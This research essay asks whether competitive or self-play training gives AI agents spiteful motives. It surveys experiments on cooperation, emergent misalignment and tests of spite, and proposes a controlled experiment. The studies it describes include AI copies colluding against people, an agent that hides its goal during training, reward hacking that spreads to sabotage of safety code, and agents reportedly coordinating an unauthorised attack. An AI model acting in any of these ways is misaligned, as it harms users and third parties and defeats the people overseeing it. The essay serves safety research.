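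Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing against themselves. Four models played a 20-round game in which players received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The pool grew by 60% before the players split it equally. In the first study, the message was false, and it changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. When told this, three of the models tended to contribute less if their instructions put the common good first, and more if the instructions put their own payoff first.

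In a later study, four copies of each model actually played together. When instructed to prioritise mutual benefit, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if it was told that its partners were copies. When instructed to be selfish, Llama 4 contributed less if it was told this. Long and Teplica suspect, but are not sure, that the models were responding to information about their own abilities. A general tendency to favour copies should have raised contributions much more consistently.

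### Cooperation between copies at people's expense

Copies of an AI could cooperate in ways that harm people, just as the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma help each other and hinder the prosecutor by refusing to confess. Suppose one copy writes a program and another reviews it. The writer gets 5 points if the reviewer approves the program, and the reviewer gets 1 point for reporting a real mistake. If developers credit the reviewer with both copies' points, it will learn to keep quiet about mistakes. It's better here to score the reviewer only on its own points.

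Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents coordinated an unauthorised attack on another company over several days.

Copies could also crowd people out without conspiring. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which machines produce both goods for people and more machines. Each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into new machines, which run copies of that software. People can't change the software, but they control the electricity supply and decide what to pay for each machine.

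If buyers can see exactly what each machine's software does, an efficient economy can be stable. Machines that copy themselves too much fetch low prices, so firms give them little electricity and they don't spread. But if buyers have only measurements that are even slightly noisy, the only stable outcome is that machines produce nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

This is because small deviations are disproportionately hard to detect. Suppose a normal machine makes one copy of itself per generation, and buyers measure this with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. The likelihood of an error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at 0.1. Buyers scrap all the copies made by any machine that measures above 1.1, the most a normal machine could measure. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gets caught 12.5% of the time and leaves an average of 0.92 surviving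 copies, so its line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gets caught 0.5% of the time and leaves about 1.005, so its numbers double roughly every 140 generations. More accurate measurement makes the successful deviations smaller, but some always remain.

Ely and Szentes don't model spite or any conflict between machines. Their result also depends on people being unable to correct the software, which is a strong assumption about systems that developers retrain all the time. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, argues that people select AIs with foresight and can choose traits such as docility, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Foresight should help most against faults that people can see. Buyers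 in Ely and Szentes's model already prefer machines that serve them well, but they can't identify those that deviate only slightly.

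## Does conduct learned in competition become a lasting motive?

Developers can reward an agent for harming others by ranking it against its rivals, or by giving it games that it can win only at someone else's expense. That doesn't show that the agent will want to harm others once the contest is over, just as being paid to hit people doesn't make most boxers want to do it outside the ring.

### Wanting to win and wanting the other side to lose

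In a two-player zero-sum game, a selfish agent and a spiteful one choose the same moves, even if the spiteful one cares only about the other side's loss. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) gives a formula that weighs a player's own profit against its rivals' profits, and calls the player malicious if its own profit has no weight. At chess, such a player would look like any other, because the only way to make the opponent lose is to win.

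More training doesn't help, because the gradient update depends on the probabilities of moves and the rewards that follow, and these can be identical for both agents.

Adding a third player makes spite only a little easier to distinguish from selfishness. Suppose three players' scores always add up to zero, and an agent can take either 2 points from one rival or 3 from the other. A selfish agent takes the 3. An agent with a grudge against the first rival may take the 2 and gain one point less, so training it on its own score would discourage the grudge. But an agent that dislikes both rivals equally still behaves like a selfish one, because their combined loss always equals its own gain.

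These motives can lead to different behavior when harm brings no gain, as when an agent can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of a stranger's. An agent whose only goal is to win keeps its point. An agent whose goal is to make its opponents lose may give it up, if it treats the stranger as an opponent. An agent with only a habit of attacking might do either, depending on how closely the situation resembles the games it trained on.

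Zero-sum rewards don't determine which of these agents training produces, so that must depend on the network's biases and the rest of its training. Even the information the network receives might matter. If a game shows the opponent's remaining strength but not the agent's own score, the opponent's decline is the most readily available sign of progress, and a network might learn to value it. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by changing only what the game displays.

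### Early motives and final goals

Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how training shapes goals. In the first, which they call high path dependence, an AI starts with a loose set of motives that happen to earn reward, and some of these develop into a fairly coherent goal. By then the AI understands that it is in training, and it earns high rewards so that it can pursue its goal later.

If this account is right, the order of training matters. An AI trained first on zero-sum games might settle on its rivals' failure as a goal, and later games that penalise pointless harm would only teach it to hide that goal. Developers would do better to start with cooperative games. They would also have to predict which early motives a training method produces and what final goal those motives turn into.

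With low path dependence, the order of training makes no difference. The outcome depends only on which solutions score best on the training objective and which of those the network is biased towards, such as simpler ones. If the AI trained only on zero-sum games, the network's biases alone would determine whether it became selfish or spiteful. Adding mixed-motive games scored on each agent's own points would usually discourage open spite, but not spite that the AI hid during training. Macé and colleagues also point out that a rank-based objective could produce spite even if training worked perfectly, since an AI that fully adopted the objective would want its rivals to do badly.

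A harmful tendency could survive later training even if the agent hides nothing. Suppose an agent harms others with probability *p* whenever it gets the chance, the chance comes up in a fraction *f* of its games, and the harm costs it *c* points. In a simple two-action policy, the average update changes the log-odds of harm in proportion to

−*f* × *c* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If the chance comes up in one game in a thousand, the correction is a thousand times slower than if it came up in every game. The correction also slows as harm becomes rarer, because *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* is one half but about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. If the chance never comes up, as with the grim trigger described earlier, training makes no direct correction. Real networks use the same parameters in many situations, so learning not to attack in common situations may also reduce attacks in rare ones, but this isn't guaranteed.

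### What carried over from self-play in SPIRAL

Skills learned in competition can carry over to very different tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources. Each model played both sides, with a prompt that assigned its role. Rewards came only when the game ended: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

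The researchers adjusted each reward by subtracting a running average for that game and role, so that a player got no credit for an advantage such as moving first. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their maths scores fell from 35% to 12%.

The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to imitate 25,000 records of winning games from a larger model.

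| Model | Before training | After imitating winning games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains were large for base models, which have had no training as assistants, and small for the other two. The gains didn't require competition either. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base without an opponent, on maths problems with known answers, its average rose to 46.0, slightly higher than with self-play.

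Liu and colleagues also used another AI model to look for particular habits of reasoning. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of poker games and 71% of maths solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of poker games but only 28% of maths solutions, probably because few maths problems call for it. If hostility carried over in the same way, agents would use it only where it helped, which would make it a tool rather than a form of spite. But this is only an analogy, and a motive may not carry over the way a skill does.

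The study measured reasoning scores and games won, but not how the models treated others. Its closest test was Truth and Deception, a game absent from training in which one player tries to mislead the other. Qwen3-4B-Base won 49.6% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before self-play and 84.0% afterwards. Skill at this game isn't evidence that a model wants to deceive, and an ordinary instruction-trained model also won 75.5%.

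The negotiation game is the most relevant part of the training. The players value resources differently, so both can gain from trade, but the reward depends only on who wins. As with relative scoring, this turns a mixed-motive game into a zero-sum one and could teach a model to refuse deals that help its partner more than itself. Nobody seems to have checked whether models trained this way still refuse such deals when they are not being scored.

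In a 2023 bargaining experiment by Fu and colleagues, repeated play and self-critique made language models more aggressive, but this is weaker evidence of carry-over. The models learned from feedback they read between rounds. Their parameters did not change, so whatever they learned disappeared when the conversation ended.

### When narrow misconduct spreads

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for the flawed code for a computer security class. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking, or getting a high score by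 cheating. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged code meant for safety research, but the bad behaviour spread much less when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

These studies make it more plausible that attacks learned in competition could alter how a model behaves elsewhere. They also suggest that the result depends on how the model interprets its behaviour. Bluffing at poker is within the rules, so it may resemble the security class more than the hidden flaws. Wrecking a partner's work to beat that partner might be closer to real misconduct. Developers who need competitive training could try telling the model that it is playing a game in which attacks are allowed, though nobody seems to have tested whether this prevents spite.

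Neither study shows that a model became spiteful, because a model can give malicious answers without giving anything up, and sabotage can serve some further purpose. The behaviour the models first learned was also misconduct rather than success against a rival. El and Zou did train models to win over audiences, but they looked for dishonesty in the same tasks they had trained on. Researchers also disagree about how far emergent misalignment generalises, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether it is a robust phenomenon.

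A model could also acquire spite from another model. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up traits from a teacher's output even though the training data never refers to them. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of several ways that misalignment spreads. If spite can spread this way, a developer who trained a new model on a spiteful model's answers could pass the spite on even after removing every vengeful sentence.

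### Hostility picked up during a game

In Chang and colleagues' own experiment, three language models played five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating but risk getting nothing if a partner backs out. The models talked to each other before each decision and were not retrained. In some games, all three had the same default instructions, which described them as competitive game players. In others, one had these instructions, another was told to value cooperation and the wellbeing of others, and the third was told to win by any means necessary.

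Before and after each game, the player with the default instructions answered yes-or-no questions about its character, up to 1,000 for each of 12 traits. The table shows how its scores changed, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for games in which all players had the same instructions, and the second is for games with a malicious player.

| Model | Agreeableness | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy |
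|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 / −15 | +14 / +25 | +9 / +16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −17 / −32 | +6 / +36 | +17 / +35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +4 / +3 | −9 / −8 | −1 / +1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 / 0 | 0 / +1 | +1 / +2 |

In self-reports, Llama and DeepSeek became markedly more antisocial, especially after encountering a malicious player. The other two models changed little or became less antisocial, so the effect of competition differs between models even within a conversation.

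Repeating the original instructions before every response made things worse, and Llama's Machiavellianism score rose by 45 points. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the instructions leaving out much of a model's usual character, such as its agreeableness. A simpler explanation is that the researchers kept reminding the model to be competitive. When they added statements that matched the model's character before the game, the score rose by only 4 points.

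These changes aren't lasting motives. The model's parameters stayed the same, and it answered the second questionnaire with the game still in its context, so the changes wouldn't carry over to a new conversation. They could last if developers later trained a model on such conversations. The questionnaires also recorded only what the models said about themselves, and didn't test whether a model would give something up to hurt another player.

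### Tests of spite in language models

The closest existing test is the point-allocation game in *neuralFOMO*. In one version, option A gave the model 5 points and its peer 7, option B gave the model 4 and its peer 2, option C gave the model 1 and its peer −1, and option D took points from both. A selfish model would choose A. A model that chooses B gives up 1 point to take 5 from its peer, but it also moves ahead, so a wish to win would explain the choice. If it chooses C instead of B, both lose another 3 points and its lead stays at 2. Only a model that cared about its peer's loss at least as much as its own gain would have a reason to choose C.

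The study's labels obscure this distinction. It describes Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as consistently cooperative, although that model reliably chose B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also chose B every time, and gave ethical reasons for it. A measure the paper calls self-interest rises as a model gives up its own points. The clearest candidate for spite is Qwen3-30B, which in one conversation gave up 4 points to lower its peer's score after seeing the peer make an aggressive move, but that could equally be punishment. The models were also told that the exercise was an evaluation out of 100 points and who was ahead, which gave every model a reason to care about rank.

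Models sometimes hurt themselves and others by mistake. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models in groups of five and counted how often they broke a public promise in a way that lowered both their own payoff and the group's, which the paper calls sabotage. Averages over six games ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2, but these averages combine very different games. In one, five diners split a bill equally, and an expensive dish gives 5 more units of enjoyment but adds 6 to the bill. Ordering it raises the diner's payoff by 3.8 units and lowers the group's by 1, while switching to the cheap dish does the reverse. Neither choice lowers both payoffs, so every model's sabotage rate in this game had to be zero.

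Most of the sabotage occurred in a fishing game, where rates ranged from 16% to 53%, and in a game about whether to visit a crowded bar. In both, a model can easily misjudge what the others will do. A greedy model that expects the others to fish less could ruin the stock for everyone, including itself. To separate spite from error, researchers would have to ask each model what it expected to happen.

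Tests of punishment are more common. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a participant sees someone divide 30 points with another person and can wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up a required number of its own 10 points, from 0 to 9. The test alone can't show spite, since the divider may have behaved unfairly, but varying that number is a good way to measure how much an agent wants to do harm.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studies the opposite of spite, concern for the welfare of other models. Grok 4.3 almost never comforted another agent in distress, but it was the most willing of five models to give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another agent could work. Claude Opus 4.8 offered much more comfort than material help. Friendly or hostile language therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model will give up. Claude and Gemini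 also treated models from their own family better than other models, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. A low score on such a test may reflect indifference rather than spite.

Some studies compare models with different training, but they measure cooperation rather than spite. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 share money in a public goods game. In the second half of the game, the base versions contributed less than the instruction-tuned versions, by about 8% of the maximum. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less. Developers commonly train reasoning models alone, on problems with checkable answers, so a model may become less cooperative without competing against a rival.

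No published test seems to compare how willing a model is to pay to harm others after competitive training and after solitary training.

### The missing experiment

In the experiment proposed earlier, copies of one model would train under different kinds of scoring. The experiment could also compare zero-sum and mixed-motive games, as Finnveden suggests for Forethought. It would need six groups of copies.

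| Copies | Games or task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum only | Poker and similar games | Win or loss |
| Mixed-motive, absolute | Trading and sharing resources | Own points |
| Mixed-motive, relative | The same trading and sharing games | Own points minus the rivals' average |
| Both kinds of game | Half of each | Win or loss, or own points |
| Trained alone | Written advice on the same games | Human ratings |
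| Not trained further | None | None |

The experiment doesn't need relative scoring in the zero-sum games, because with two players it would only double each agent's score. The two mixed-motive rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how agents are scored. Researchers are already training language models in mixed-motive games. For example, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training meant to teach models to cooperate without letting others exploit them.

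After training, each copy would face the help-or-harm choice from Watson and colleagues' experiment, using points it has been trained to value. Nobody would rank the results, and nothing would suggest that anyone was watching. Hammond and colleagues recommend this kind of concealed test for other misconduct between agents. The instructions should avoid words such as "opponent" and "punish", because Campedelli and colleagues found in 2024 that merely assigning roles to language models could lead to coercion and manipulation.

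Researchers could estimate the strength of any spite by varying the price. Giving up 1 point to destroy only 1, for example, implies a weight of more than 1 on the other's loss, compared with one third when the same point destroys 3. They could also use the social value orientation slider, a standard test for people that *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies to language models. The subject chooses between divisions of points six times, and the test turns its average choices into an angle:

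arctan((other's average − 50) / (own average − 50))

Someone who keeps an average of 90 and leaves the other person an average of 38.3 scores about −16° on the slider test, which classes anyone below about −12° as competitive. But a competitive subject may only want to be ahead, so the slider can't replace the choice made without a ranking.

Several controls would help to rule out other explanations:

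- Copies could also pay to destroy points that belong to nobody. If they do this as often, they have a habit of destruction or don't understand the choice.
- Some tests should require an unfamiliar action to do harm, such as withholding a message, so that a habit of choosing "attack" can't explain the result.
- Each copy should state what every option would do before it chooses.
- The stranger should sometimes be a person, sometimes a copy and sometimes a different AI.
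- In some tests the stranger should first take something from the copy, because spite may appear only after provocation.
- Some copies should play the same games in the opposite order, to test for path dependence.

All the copies would then go through the same ordinary assistant training and take new versions of the tests. Finnveden warns that fine-tuning may produce only a shallow fix for the cases developers can test, so the new versions should look different from anything in training.

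Greater harm by the copies scored by rank, the result described earlier, would support the view that competition selects for spite, but only if those copies left ownerless points alone. If only the zero-sum copies gave up points to harm strangers, the choice of games would matter more than scoring by rank. The cooperative view predicts that copies scored on their own points in mixed-motive games will help strangers more than untrained copies do, at least if the games reward cooperation. Critics of human scoring would expect the copies trained on ratings to behave well when someone seems to be watching and worse otherwise, or to give a false account of what they did. If every group behaved alike, the model's original training would probably matter more than any of these methods.

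Small differences would be hard to detect. Telling a 5% rate of harm from a 10% rate takes roughly 430 independent choices per group. Choices by the same trained copy aren't independent, so researchers would need several training runs for each method. This is practical for small models. One SPIRAL run on the 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight graphics processors. At that rate, five runs for each of the six rows would take at most about a month on one such machine, not counting the human ratings and the later training. However, a model that small may not track what others want at all, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with larger models before being much reassured by a finding of no spite.
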